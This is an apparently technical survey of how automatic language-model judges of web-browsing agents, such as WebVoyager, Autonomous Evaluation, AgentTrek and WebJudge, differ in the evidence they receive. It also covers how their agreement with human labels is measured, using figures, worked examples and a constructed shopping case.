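# Automatic evaluators for web agents: what WebVoyager, Autonomous Evaluation, AgentTrek and their successors take as input, and the trade-offs

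## What a judge of a browsing agent decides, and how its accuracy is measured

A web agent is a program in which a language model operates a browser for a user, who states a task in ordinary words. The model looks at the current page, chooses an action such as clicking, typing or scrolling, and repeats this with each resulting page until it decides to stop or runs out of steps. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a run in which the task was to find an iPad accessory on Apple's website and check the closest pickup point to zip code 90038. The agent navigated the site and answered "Apple Tower Theatre".

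An automatic evaluator, or judge, is a language model that classifies an agent's attempt at a task as a success or a failure, based on the record of the attempt. Researchers use these verdicts to rank agents and to select attempts worth training new agents on, so a judge's mistakes affect both the rankings and the training data.

The record holds several kinds of evidence, and the judges in WebVoyager, Autonomous Evaluation and AgentTrek each use a different selection, as do later designs such as WebJudge. The choice affects how closely the verdicts match careful human judgement (fidelity) and the range of agents and websites on which the judge can work (applicability). *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's browsing agent Operator does not provide its intermediate reasoning and that another agent, SeeAct, returns no final message to the user. A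 judge that requires the missing evidence cannot evaluate that agent.

### The record of one attempt

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, give the record, or trajectory, a compact notation. Let *o*ᵢ be the observation of the browser at step *i*, *a*ᵢ the action the agent takes there, and *r*ᵢ the reasoning it writes for choosing that action. The browser engine *B* turns one observation into the next, so that *o*ᵢ₊₁ = *B*(*o*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ), and the whole trajectory is

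*o*₁, (*r*₁, *a*₁), *o*₂, (*r*₂, *a*₂), …, *o*ₙ₋₁, (*r*ₙ₋₁, *a*ₙ₋₁), *o*ₙ.

Each observation contains three views of one page: a screenshot, the DOM tree (the browser's internal model of the page) and the accessibility tree (a structured text description of the page's elements that browsers produce for assistive software). The final response, the message an agent gives the user when it stops, has no separate symbol. In WebVoyager, it is part of the last *a*, because the agent delivers it through an "Answer" action that ends the run.

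A judge seldom receives all of this. A function that Lù and colleagues write as *R*ⱼ first turns the trajectory into the text and images that the judging model reads, and most of the differences between judges lie in this function. It can simply list the actions, or it can use a second language model to summarize the pages first.

A judge's decision often depends on a small detail. One task in the study by Xue and colleagues was to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012 on the car-pricing site KBB, with the highest price first. Operator failed because it set the year filter to 2001–2012, an error that a judge can catch only if its input shows the filter.

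### Why rules and human reviewers do not suffice

The older way to score an agent is a hand-written test for each task. WebArena, a benchmark that runs on six self-hosted websites, uses such tests to match strings in the answer, inspect the page's HTML or compare the final URL. Lù and colleagues compared tests like these with expert reviewers' judgments across five benchmarks. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes, but the tests passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts counted as successes. For example, one WebArena task is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The test accepts only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it fails an agent that names the right park in a full sentence.

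Such misses affect some agents more than others. On WebArena, the experts' judgments gave success rates of 42.3% for an agent built on GPT-4o and 33.3% for one built on Qwen2.5-VL. Under the rules, the rates were 25.6% and 29.5%, which reverses the order.

Live websites make matters worse because they change after the test tasks are written. Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real sites, and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference solution. Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has also needed repairs. According to its change log, 36 of its 300 tasks were replaced on 3 November 2025 because they no longer worked or had run into CAPTCHA checks, and ten more were replaced by 2 January 2026.

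Many tasks also lack a fixed answer to test for. *WebVoyager* has a stable reference answer for only 22.3% of its 643 tasks. The others were open-ended, had too many valid answers to list, or asked for information that changes, such as flight prices. *WebCanvas* tried a more forgiving rule, which checks for key intermediate states on the way to the goal. It defines 2,439 of these states across 542 tasks. Xue and colleagues object that these states are still particular URLs and page elements, which sites keep changing.

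Rule-based checks can still be much more accurate than a judge when the evaluator controls the software and can read its internal state. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both with human verdicts on 120 desktop tasks, and the rule-based checks matched the humans on 113 while a language-model judge matched them on 95. But nobody outside Apple can query Apple's database to check whether an order went through. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also note in *OSReward* that a rule-based check can't score a stored trajectory whose live environment no longer exists.

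People can read any trajectory, but it takes them a long time. Sun and colleagues had three annotators label each of 1,019 attempts by computer-using agents, and two senior reviewers settled the cases where the three disagreed. The whole process took roughly 800 hours, or about three quarters of an hour per finished label. At that rate, a million labels, a plausible number for a training run, would take close to 800,000 hours.

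Human evaluation is manageable for a single agent on a single benchmark. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that maintains Online-Mind2Web, keeps a human-scored leaderboard beside the automatic one and promises results within a few days. It achieves that speed by outsourcing the work, since July 2026 to Careerflow (Kohli, 2026, *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*). A developer who changes an agent several times a day cannot wait days for each result.

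### Five numbers and a baseline

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and careful reviewers find that 30 succeeded. A judge reads the records of the same 100 attempts. It passes 20 of the 30 successes and rejects the other 10 (false negatives). It rejects 60 of the 70 failures and passes the other 10 (false positives).

The agreement rate is the share of attempts on which the judge and humans give the same verdict, here (20 + 60)/100 = 80%. Precision is the share of judged successes that are real, 20 out of 30, or 67%. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, also 20 out of 30. Some papers instead report the false-positive rate, the share of real failures that the judge marks as successes, which here is 10 out of 70, or 14%.

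The success-rate gap compares only the totals. The judge and the humans both count 30 successes, so the gap is zero, although a fifth of the judge's verdicts are wrong, because its errors cancel out. This may not matter to someone who wants a single figure for a leaderboard, but someone who trains a new agent on the 30 attempts that the judge passed will be training on 10 failures. Studies of several agents usually average the absolute gaps, so that an overestimate for one agent doesn't cancel out an underestimate for another.

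Agreement rates can also mislead when most attempts fail. A judge that always answers "failure" without reading anything agrees with the humans on 70 of these 100 attempts, because 70 of them failed. An agreement rate therefore means little until it is compared with this baseline.

| Measure | Judge with 10 errors each way | Always "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 80% | 70% |
| Precision | 67% | undefined (no judged successes) |
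| Recall | 67% | 0% |
| Success-rate gap | 0 points | 30 points too low |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0 |

Cohen's kappa, in the last row, builds a correction for chance into the score. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement that two raters would reach by handing out verdicts at random, each at their own success rate, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, both raters pass 30% of attempts, so *p*ₑ = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and κ = (0.80 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.52.

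WebVoyager's published figures show the same calculation on real data. On a subset of 300 tasks, WebVoyager reports that a GPT-4V judge agreed with humans 85.3% of the time and passed 58.3% of the attempts. The paper gives the agent's success rate under human evaluation as 59.1%, but for all 643 tasks. If the rate on the subset was about the same, chance agreement is 0.583 × 0.591 + 0.417 × 0.409, or 51.5%, and κ = (0.853 − 0.515)/0.485 = 0.70, which matches the reported value. κ changes little if the subset's rate was different, since a human rate of 50% would give 0.71 and one of 65% would give 0.69. If the rate was about the same, the judge's success rate is within one percentage point of the human rate, even though roughly one in seven of its verdicts differ from the human ones.

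WebVoyager's agent succeeded a little more than half the time, and at such rates agreement and kappa lead to similar conclusions. They diverge when one verdict is much more common than the other. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a language-model judge with a rule-based check on 1,917 records of tool-using agents, to determine whether the evidence in each record supported the answer. The two agreed on 77.6% of the records, but kappa was only 0.09. The judge found 6.4% of the answers supported and the check found 20.9%, so two raters giving random verdicts at those rates would have agreed about 75% of the time.

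Kappa also shifts with the success rate, so it is awkward to compare across agents. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of human annotators agreed more often on one agent's attempts than on another's (98.6% versus 97.7%), but their kappa was lower (0.86 versus 0.88).

### The two sets of human labels

All of these measures compare a judge's verdicts with human ones. Most of the evidence on how useful each input is comes from two 2025 collections of human verdicts, which differ in ways that affect how to interpret a score.

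Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Xue and colleagues took 167 of them unchanged from Mind2Web, rewrote 24 more, took 34 from the WebCanvas dataset and wrote 75 themselves. They ran six agents on the tasks: SeeAct, Agent-E, Browser Use, two versions of Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, and Operator. At least two annotators labelled each attempt, and a third settled any conflict. Four of the agents succeeded on 28–31% of tasks by these labels, Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3% and Operator on 61.3%. A judge that marked every attempt as a failure would therefore agree with the labels on about 70% of attempts by the four weaker agents and 39% of Operator's, so an agreement rate of 80% would be a much stronger result on Operator's attempts than on Agent-E's.

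AgentRewardBench, by Lù and colleagues, contains 1,302 trajectories on 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks. Most of the tasks run on controlled sites, either the replicas of WebArena and VisualWebArena or the business software of WorkArena and WorkArena++. Only the 33 tasks from AssistantBench use the open web. The agents run on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Six experts, all researchers on web agents, judged whether each attempt succeeded, whether it risked unwanted side effects, and whether the agent kept repeating the same actions.

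*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) later sorted these labels by how the attempts ended. The experts marked 356 of the 1,302 attempts as successes, so a judge that always answered "failure" would agree with them 73% of the time. Only 44 of the 707 attempts in which the agent ran out of steps succeeded, compared with 312 of the 595 in which it stopped by itself. A rule that ignored the task and passed every attempt the agent ended itself would therefore agree with the experts 75% of the time, with a recall of 88%, a precision of 52% and a kappa of about 0.48. A judge has to do better than this rule before its agreement with the experts can be taken as evidence that it understood what happened on the pages.

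The annotators of the two sets saw different evidence, which affects what their labels measure. For Online-Mind2Web, they saw the task description, the action history and the screenshots. One of the tasks is to find the economy-class baggage allowance on Qatar Airways. If an agent opened the right page but told the user the wrong weight, the error would not appear in any of those three inputs. "Correct" here therefore comes close to meaning that the browser reached the right state, whatever the agent said afterwards. WebJudge, which the same team designed, uses the same three inputs, which gives it some advantage on these labels over a judge that also considers the final response.

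The AgentRewardBench experts saw screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning, and could consult the accessibility trees and the environment itself when screenshots were not enough. A judge that receives only the final screenshot is therefore compared with people who had more evidence.

For tool-calling agents, *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gives annotators exactly the same input as the judge, which neither team did. That design isolates how well the judge reasons about its evidence, but it cannot show whether the evidence was sufficient. Comparing inputs requires knowing this, so AgentRewardBench's better-informed annotators are more useful here.

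Even well-informed people sometimes disagree about whether an agent succeeded. In AgentRewardBench, a second annotator reviewed the GPT-4o agent's WebArena attempts and gave the same success label as the first 89.3% of the time. The three annotators of WebVoyager's 300-task subset reached a Fleiss's kappa (the version for more than two raters) of 0.7 before they discussed their differences.

Rosset and colleagues hired outside annotators to label 106 new attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Pairs of annotators agreed 79.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. After seeing an automatic verifier's verdicts and reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly all from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the verifier's output showed the annotators failures they had missed. The annotators may also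 have deferred to the verifier to some extent.

The same team re-read 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench labels as successes and disputed 8. In one of the 8, the task was to open the item whose picture is a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot. The sample is small, and the team applied its own guidelines for what counts as success. Still, a judge that rejected those 8 attempts would have lower recall on AgentRewardBench, even though those verdicts may well be right.

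## What the three judges are given: WebVoyager, Autonomous Evaluation and AgentTrek

The judges of WebVoyager, Autonomous Evaluation and AgentTrek all date from 2024. Each consists of a prompt for a general-purpose model and a rule for which parts of the trajectory the prompt includes. The original models are long out of date, but anyone can use the same prompt and rule with a newer one, as Xue and colleagues did in 2025 with GPT-4o and o4-mini.

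### Purposes and outputs

WebVoyager (January 2024) mainly presents a browsing agent and a benchmark for it. The paper uses human evaluation as its main measure and adds a judge to test whether GPT-4V could replace the human evaluators. The judge receives the task, the agent's final response and the last *k* screenshots. The researcher chooses *k*, and a large enough value includes every screenshot from the run. The judge does not receive the list of actions or the agent's reasoning, and it returns a single verdict on whether the agent completed the task.

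The human raters saw every screenshot and every action, so some of the judge's disagreements with them may come from missing evidence.

WebVoyager's judge receives the last *k* screenshots, and *k* can be set to include all of them. Sending them all was practical because *WebVoyager* limited its agent to 15 steps. When Xue and colleagues tested Operator, it often produced more than 100 screenshots in one attempt. They describe WebVoyager's judge as receiving all screenshots, which is only one setting of *k*. The judge in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (2024), a method for training web agents, takes the same kinds of input with *k* = 3: the task, the agent's answer and the last three screenshots. It returns "SUCCESS" or "NOT SUCCESS".

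For WebVoyager the judge was a side project. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, made judging their main subject in April of that year. They define their judge as a function

*r* = evaluate(*x*, *a*, *s*),

where *x* is the user's instruction, *a* is the sequence of actions written as text, and *s* is the sequence of screenshots. The output *r* is a list with one score per step. When the judge gives a verdict on the whole attempt, every score is 0 except the last, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The judge can also score each step separately. A step then gets 1 if it completes the task, a score *p* ≥ 0 if it makes progress, and a negative score if it contributes nothing. A verdict on the whole attempt takes one call to the model, whereas step scores take one call per step.

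In most of the experiments, the judge received the instruction, the full action history and only the last screenshot, although the formula suggests that it receives all the screenshots. The exception was a set of tests on iPhone tasks, where the judge scored individual steps and received the whole sequence of screenshots. Scoring steps requires the whole sequence because the last screenshot reveals little about whether an earlier step helped.

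Pan and colleagues used these verdicts to improve agents as well as to rank them. One method, Reflexion, lets an agent that has failed write a note on what went wrong and try again with the note in its prompt. They used the judge instead of WebArena's hand-written tests to decide whether an attempt had failed. Reflexion with the judge raised the success rate of the best GPT-4 agent on WebArena by up to 29% in relative terms. On the iPhone tasks, which had no existing benchmark or training data, they trained an agent on attempts that the judge had selected, for a relative improvement of around 75%.

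The WebArena agent in these tests worked from a text version of each page, while the judge worked from a screenshot. The two inputs can differ because the browser can produce a screenshot whatever the agent reads. Screenshots are therefore easier to obtain than reasoning, which only the agent can supply. Operator runs in OpenAI's own remote browser and had no programming interface at the time, but Xue and colleagues could still collect screenshots and actions from the web page where users watch it work.

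AgentTrek appeared in December 2024 as a way to produce training data. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentTrek*, collected how-to tutorials from the web and had a GPT-4o agent follow them on live sites. A GPT-4o judge then decided which attempts were good enough to keep. From 23,430 tutorials the process yielded 10,398 trajectories on 127 websites. The judge's input is the sequence

*d*, *r*₁, *a*₁, *r*₂, *a*₂, …, *r*ₙ, *a*ₙ,

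where *d* is the task description and *r* again stands for the agent's reasoning, not for a score. The tutorials also came with step-by-step instructions and a description of the expected result, but the judge's prompt has no slot for either. It has one slot for the task and one for the trajectory.

AgentTrek describes the judge's output as an overall verdict, an analysis of each step, and the earliest point of failure, if there is one. However, the prompt printed in the paper requests only the judge's thoughts and a status, "success" or "failure". It doesn't mention the earliest failure, so a judge could name the failing step in its thoughts but doesn't have to.

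The same prompt defines success leniently. Under its rules, the judge should pass an attempt that has more than eight correct actions, omits only the final save, or completes one of two subtasks. These rules make some sense for filtering training data, since a mostly correct demonstration may still be worth training on, but on a leaderboard they would credit agents with unfinished tasks. They also complicate any comparison of inputs, because they can lead AgentTrek's judge to disagree with human reviewers even when it has enough evidence.

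### Does AgentTrek's judge receive screenshots?

Xue and colleagues published a table of the inputs each judge requires, which lists screenshots for AgentTrek. But the method and related-work sections of the AgentTrek paper give the inputs as the task description, the actions and the reasoning. The printed prompt has no place for an image. It includes the instruction that the reasoning before each action shows what the agent observed, which makes most sense if the judge cannot see the page itself. Xue and colleagues list the same three inputs for AgentTrek in their related-work section, so their table contradicts their text.

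AgentTrek's cost figures support the reading that its judge receives only text. Running the agent on 1,000 tasks cost $215.36 and used an average of 86,114 tokens per task, or $2.50 per million tokens (tokens are the small units of text or image that a model processes and its provider charges for). Judging 1,000 trajectories cost $3.10, which at the same price pays for about 1,240 tokens each. The judge's instructions run to more than 400 words and would use close to half of those tokens. Xu and colleagues put a 720p screenshot at 1,200 tokens for a different model, Qwen2-VL. If GPT-4o needed a similar number, the remaining tokens would not have covered even one such screenshot, and the average trajectory has 12 steps.

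The error may come from the judge's name. Xu and colleagues call it a "VLM evaluator", short for vision-language model, because GPT-4o can read images. The README in the project's code repository, xlang-ai's *AgentTrek*, covers how to install and test the trained agent but not the judge. The judge almost certainly worked from text alone. If Xue and colleagues added screenshots when they ran AgentTrek's judge for their later comparison, they tested a different judge from the one Xu and colleagues built.

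AgentTrek recorded screenshots, along with video and copies of each page's code, so it could have sent the screenshots to the judge. At the rates above, sending 12 screenshots would have added about 3.6 cents per trajectory to the 21.5 cents it cost to produce one.

Without them, the judge depends on the agent's own account of each page. In one failed run in the paper, the task, taken from an expired tutorial, was to reserve a table at a top Boston restaurant for April 22. The booking calendar opened on October 2024, and the agent mentioned this in its reasoning, along with error messages about buttons it could not find. A judge can recognise the failure from that text. The agent also wrote that April 2024 is 18 months before October 2024, when the gap is six months. A judge can catch that mistake with simple arithmetic, but if the agent had misread a price on the page, a text-only judge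 would usually have had nothing to check it against.

### Required, optional and ignored inputs

An input is required if the judge can't work as designed without it, optional if the judge uses it whenever the agent supplies it, and ignored if the judge never uses it. For reasoning and final responses, the table by Xue and colleagues records only whether a judge can work without them, so it doesn't distinguish optional inputs from ignored ones. The table below does, and it lists the entries from the original designs beside those of Xue and colleagues.

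| Input | Basis | WebVoyager | Autonomous Evaluation | AgentTrek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Original design | Required (last *k*) | Required (usually the last one) | Ignored |
| | Xue and colleagues | Used | Used | Used |
| Action history | Original design | Ignored | Required | Required |
| | Xue and colleagues | Not used | Used | Used |
| Intermediate reasoning | Original design | Ignored | Ignored | Required |
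| | Xue and colleagues | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Final response | Original design | Required | Optional | Ignored as a separate input |
| | Xue and colleagues | Needed | Not needed in their test on SeeAct | Not needed |

The final response is the least obvious of Autonomous Evaluation's inputs. Pan and colleagues' formula omits it, but the prompt has a slot for it. Xue and colleagues used this judge to evaluate SeeAct, which returns no final response, so the slot can be left empty. They report no score from the WebVoyager judge for SeeAct.

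Making an input optional, such as the agent's answer, lets a judge evaluate more agents, but the judge then has different evidence for different agents. Pan and colleagues use the example task "Tell me the cost of my latest canceled order". If an agent replies with an amount, the judge can check it against the page. If the agent returns nothing, the judge has to decide whether opening the right order is enough. Two agents that did equally well in the browser could therefore get different verdicts, and a leaderboard would not show why.

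A judge that ignores an input avoids that problem and can also evaluate agents that don't provide it. Autonomous Evaluation can judge Operator, but AgentTrek's judge needs the agent's reasoning, which Operator does not provide. AgentTrek's judge would still return a verdict if the reasoning were deleted from its prompt, but it would have only a list of actions, and the accuracy that Xu and colleagues measured would no longer apply.

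A judge that doesn't take a particular input separately may still receive it as part of another input. The last action of WebVoyager's agent contains its final response, so a judge that reads the complete action history also reads the response. AgentTrek's judge likewise receives the response whenever the last action contains a message to the user. When Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on AgentRewardBench, they combined each action with the reasoning behind it and entered the pair as a single action. WebJudge doesn't require reasoning, but it received it in that test, so its scores there don't show how well it performs without reasoning.

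### A constructed example: pajamas under $40

One task in Online-Mind2Web is to search the Macy's website for boys' infant pajamas below $40. The run described here is a hypothetical attempt at this task, used to show what each judge would receive.

The agent clicks the search box, types "boys infant pajamas" and presses Enter (steps 1–3). It opens the price menu at step 4 and clicks "Under $40" at step 5. The results reload with an "Under $40" tag at the top. At step 6 the agent notes in its reasoning that the price filter is on. It scrolls down from step 6 to step 11, and the tag moves out of view. The last screenshot shows four sets of pajamas priced between $14 and $32. At step 12 the agent answers that it has found boys' infant pajamas under $40, and stops.

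Suppose the site failed to register the click at step 5. No tag appears, and the results still include pajamas that cost more than $40. The agent doesn't notice, so it writes the same reasoning, takes the same actions and gives the same answer. The pajamas on the last few screens happen to be cheap. This attempt failed because the agent never narrowed the results to the user's price limit.

| Judge | Evidence about the price filter | Can it tell the two runs apart? |
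|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, last 3 screenshots | Low prices on the last screens; the agent's answer | No |
| WebVoyager, all screenshots | The tag after step 5, present or missing; the agent's answer | Yes |
| Autonomous Evaluation, last screenshot | The click at step 5, as text; low prices on the last screen; the agent's answer | No |
| AgentTrek | The click at step 5, as text; the agent's remark that the filter is on | No |

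In this case only the screenshot from step 5 helps, because screenshots show whether an action worked. The action history shows what the agent left out, so it would help if the agent had forgotten about the price and never clicked the filter. The judges in Autonomous Evaluation and AgentTrek could then see that the click was missing, while WebVoyager's judge, with three screenshots, would still see only cheap pajamas and a confident answer.

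AgentTrek's judge could detect the failed click if the agent noticed it and wrote about it. Even then, the judge might pass the attempt, because 11 of the 12 actions went as intended and, under its prompt, more than eight correct actions count as a success.

The result for Autonomous Evaluation also depends on how much of the page the agent's screenshots capture. According to Xue and colleagues, Browser Use, Claude Computer Use and Operator capture only the visible part, whereas SeeAct and Agent-E capture an extended image of the full page. In a full-page image, the tag at the top would still appear at step 11, however far the agent had scrolled. Autonomous Evaluation could then tell the two runs apart from that one screenshot, if GPT-4V could read a small tag in a very tall image.

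Later judges can find the filter in other ways. Shopping sites often put the active filters in the page's URL, which none of the three 2024 designs lists as an input. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) reports better evaluation when the judge receives the URL as well as the screenshot, because URLs can contain details such as places and dates. *Odysseys* (2026) gives its judge the full action history and the screenshots in chronological order, and has it assess one requirement at a time. To check the price limit, that judge could compare the click at step 5 with the screenshot of the page that followed, if it was attached.

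## Screenshots: the last one, the last few or all

The browser produces the screenshots, so an error in the agent's reasoning or answer does not carry over into them. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the user asked what the health site WebMD says about burnout. The agent replied that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition tied to stress and emotional exhaustion. But it had only reached a page of search results with loosely related titles, such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout", and the claim never appeared on screen. A judge that reads only the agent's text would have little reason to doubt such a plausible answer.

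Language models tend to favour text that a language model wrote. Xue and colleagues also argue that this bias should matter less when the judge mainly looks at web pages, but they did not test this.

A screenshot shows one area of a page at one moment, so it misses anything off screen or already replaced. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* gives an example from the travel site Momondo. The agent had set the right rental type, location and dates when a CAPTCHA blocked it. The search settings were still in the page's URL, but a judge given only a screenshot of the CAPTCHA could not check them.

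Screenshots also don't show what the agent did between one page and the next. One of the judges for phone agents in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) makes up for this with marks drawn on the images, such as a red dot where the agent tapped.

A judge can overlook evidence even when it is visible in the screenshot. In a WebArena run that Pan and colleagues show, the agent tried to fork (copy) a code repository and the site displayed an error message. All of their judges missed the message and marked the attempt as successful.

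### WebVoyager's test with one, two, three and all screenshots

He and colleagues gave GPT-4V the same 300 attempts several times and changed only the number of screenshots.

| Screenshots | Agreement with humans | Cohen's kappa | Attempts judged successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 75.3% | 0.51 | 47.7% |
| Last two | 79.7% | 0.59 | 55.3% |
| Last three | 81.3% | 0.62 | 54.3% |
| All | 85.3% | 0.70 | 58.3% |

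Agreement rose by ten percentage points when the evaluator received all the screenshots instead of one, and six of those points came from the first two extra screenshots.

The last column makes it possible to work out which errors disappeared. With one screenshot the judge passed 143 of the 300 attempts, and with all of them it passed 175, or 32 more. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 226 attempts at first and on 256 later, or 30 more. Passing another real success adds one match, and passing another failure removes one. If *x* is the net number of additional real successes that the judge passed and *y* the net number of additional failures, then

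*x* + *y* = 32 and *x* − *y* = 30,

so *x* = 31 and *y* = 1. Nearly all of the improvement came from successes that the judge had wrongly rejected when it saw only the last page. It passed about as many failures as before.

This is probably due in part to the prompt, under which the judge must not assume anything the screenshots don't show. Many WebVoyager tasks need information from several pages. One is to find out who teaches a particular finance course on Coursera and what other courses that person teaches. If the agent found the name on one page and the other courses on the next, the last screenshot may confirm only half of a correct answer.

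In the pajamas example, an early screenshot revealed a failure. WebVoyager's results suggest that early screenshots rarely revealed failures in its runs, or that GPT-4V seldom noticed when they did.

The choice of model mattered too. With all the screenshots, kappa was 0.60 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.70 for GPT-4V and 0.72 for GPT-4o. The difference between the best and worst models is about the same as the difference between using one screenshot and three.

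### Why earlier screenshots did not help Autonomous Evaluation

Three months after WebVoyager, Pan and colleagues reported that information about earlier states had not improved their judges in preliminary tests. They gave no figures, but suggested that the models of the time were bad at processing long inputs. For this reason, they usually provided only the last screenshot.

Long inputs can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4V benefited from more screenshots in WebVoyager's test. However, "all" meant a fairly small set of images there, since WebVoyager had a limit of 15 steps and a fixed window of 1024 by 768 pixels. Pan and colleagues also tested weaker models than GPT-4V, and they don't name a particular model in their remark.

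WebVoyager's judge doesn't receive the list of actions, so earlier screenshots are its only direct record of what happened before the end. Autonomous Evaluation's judge receives the action history, which records actions such as typing a certain date or clicking a certain filter. Earlier screenshots therefore add less for this judge, although they can still show whether a click worked.

The tasks also differ. Many WebArena tasks ask the agent to reach a certain page or change something on a site, such as a setting. For these, Autonomous Evaluation's prompt directs the judge to the actions and the final state of the page, where the result usually appears. WebVoyager's tasks mostly ask for information, which an agent may collect at earlier steps.

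A benefit from additional screenshots would also have been harder to detect on WebArena, where the agent succeeded on only about 14% of tasks. In WebVoyager's test, the additional screenshots led the judge to recognise 31 more successes. That is about 17.5% of the roughly 177 successes there would have been if the agent's overall success rate of 59.1% also held for the 300 tasks. The same improvement on WebArena would affect about 2.5% of all attempts, which a preliminary test could easily miss. WebArena's hand-written tests, which served as the reference there, also fail many attempts that experts would pass, so some of the successes that a better-informed judge recognised would have counted as errors.

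The low success rate also makes it hard to tell how well the last-screenshot judge worked. GPT-4V agreed with WebArena's tests on 80.6% of attempts, but a judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed on about 85%. The 80.6% therefore doesn't show that one screenshot was enough. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would vary the number of screenshots for the same judge and attempts, both with and without the action history.

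### Attempts with more than 100 screenshots

Later agents take many more steps than WebVoyager's did. Xue and colleagues allowed 25 steps for SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E and 50 for Claude Computer Use 3.7, while Operator's attempts often produced more than 100 screenshots. When they grouped Operator's attempts by length, they found that the judges' verdicts agreed with human labels considerably less on longer attempts. This was true both of WebVoyager's judge, which receives every screenshot, and of Autonomous Evaluation's, which receives only the last one.

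They attribute the decline of WebVoyager's judge to token overload. At AgentTrek's figure of 1,200 tokens per screenshot, 15 screenshots take 18,000 tokens and 100 take 120,000. The total may exceed the model's input limit. Even when it fits, the judge has to find one or two decisive details among dozens of nearly identical pages. Nam and colleagues warn that a judge in this position may omit or invent evidence.

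Autonomous Evaluation's judge has the opposite problem, because it gets no screenshots from the middle of the attempt. Of Operator's errors, 57.7% involved filters or sorting, such as too wide a price range. The last page may no longer show a filter from an earlier step, as in the pajamas example.

Both explanations are plausible, but an attempt's length is also related to its outcome. Operator took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones, so the longer groups presumably contained more failures. Xue and colleagues found that WebVoyager's judge often marks failed attempts as successful. Such a judge would agree with humans less often on long attempts even if it processed 100 screenshots as well as ten.

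WebJudge keeps only the screenshots it scores as relevant, and its agreement stayed fairly high on attempts of up to 80 steps, so the evidence was available in the screenshots. But WebJudge also has a stricter prompt than WebVoyager's judge and, unlike that judge, receives the action history, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sending fewer images.

In a 2026 experiment that controls for more of these differences, Nam and colleagues kept the judge model and the attempts the same and changed only the form of the visual evidence. With raw screenshots, the judge's verdicts matched human labels 58–72% of the time. When a first step extracted the relevant text and visual details from the screenshots, agreement rose to 89–97%. Agreement improved in every length group, including the shorter attempts, which suggests that token overload is only part of the problem.

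The human labels in this experiment record whether the agent succeeded, but also whether it saw the evidence it needed and whether that evidence supports its claims. These additional criteria probably make the task harder for a judge working from raw images. But extraction can discard important information. In one case a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the extracted evidence left out the visual details.

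The main judge in *EVIDENT* is Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, and Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o and o4-mini. The strongest models of late 2026 may handle long series of images better, but these experiments can't show by how much.

A judge can also go through the whole attempt without reading it all at once. A3, one of the phone-agent judges in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, has a mode that lists the intermediate states a task requires, then looks for each one in a sliding window of screenshots.

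### Full-page and visible-area capture

The number of screenshots is a poor measure of how much of a site the judge can see, because some agents capture the full page and others only the visible part. A long list of search results that fits in one full-page screenshot may take five screenshots of the visible part. The last three screenshots could therefore show three different pages for SeeAct, which captures full pages, but three parts of the same page for Operator, which captures only the visible part.

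Small text can become unreadable in full-page images. If the judging model shrinks a page 1,024 pixels wide and 6,144 pixels tall to a height of 2,048, the width falls to 341 pixels. WebVoyager rejected open models such as LLaVA for web browsing because they reduced images to 336 by 336 pixels or less, which made small fonts unrecognisable. A model that cuts the tall image into full-resolution tiles avoids this problem but uses more tokens.

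A full-page screenshot can also include details the agent never saw, if the agent was shown only the visible part of the page. The judge may then wrongly credit the agent with checking them. This matters little if the task was to reach a certain page, but a great deal if the judge has to decide whether the agent's answer is based on evidence.

Xue and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of capture, although their study was not designed to make one. Autonomous Evaluation's judge depends on a single screenshot, so it should benefit most from a full-page one. Four of the agents had nearly the same success rate, so the agreement rates on their attempts are fairly comparable.

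| Agent | Capture | Agreement, GPT-4o judge | Agreement, o4-mini judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | Full page | 84.7% | 79.7% |
| Agent-E | Full page | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Browser Use | Visible area | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | Visible area | 83.7% | 84.3% |

With GPT-4o, the two full-page agents do better, but with o4-mini, the visible-area agents do slightly better on average. If full-page capture helps this judge, the effect is too small or too dependent on the model to show up here. The agents also differ in other ways, such as how they describe their actions.

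### The changing WebVoyager protocol

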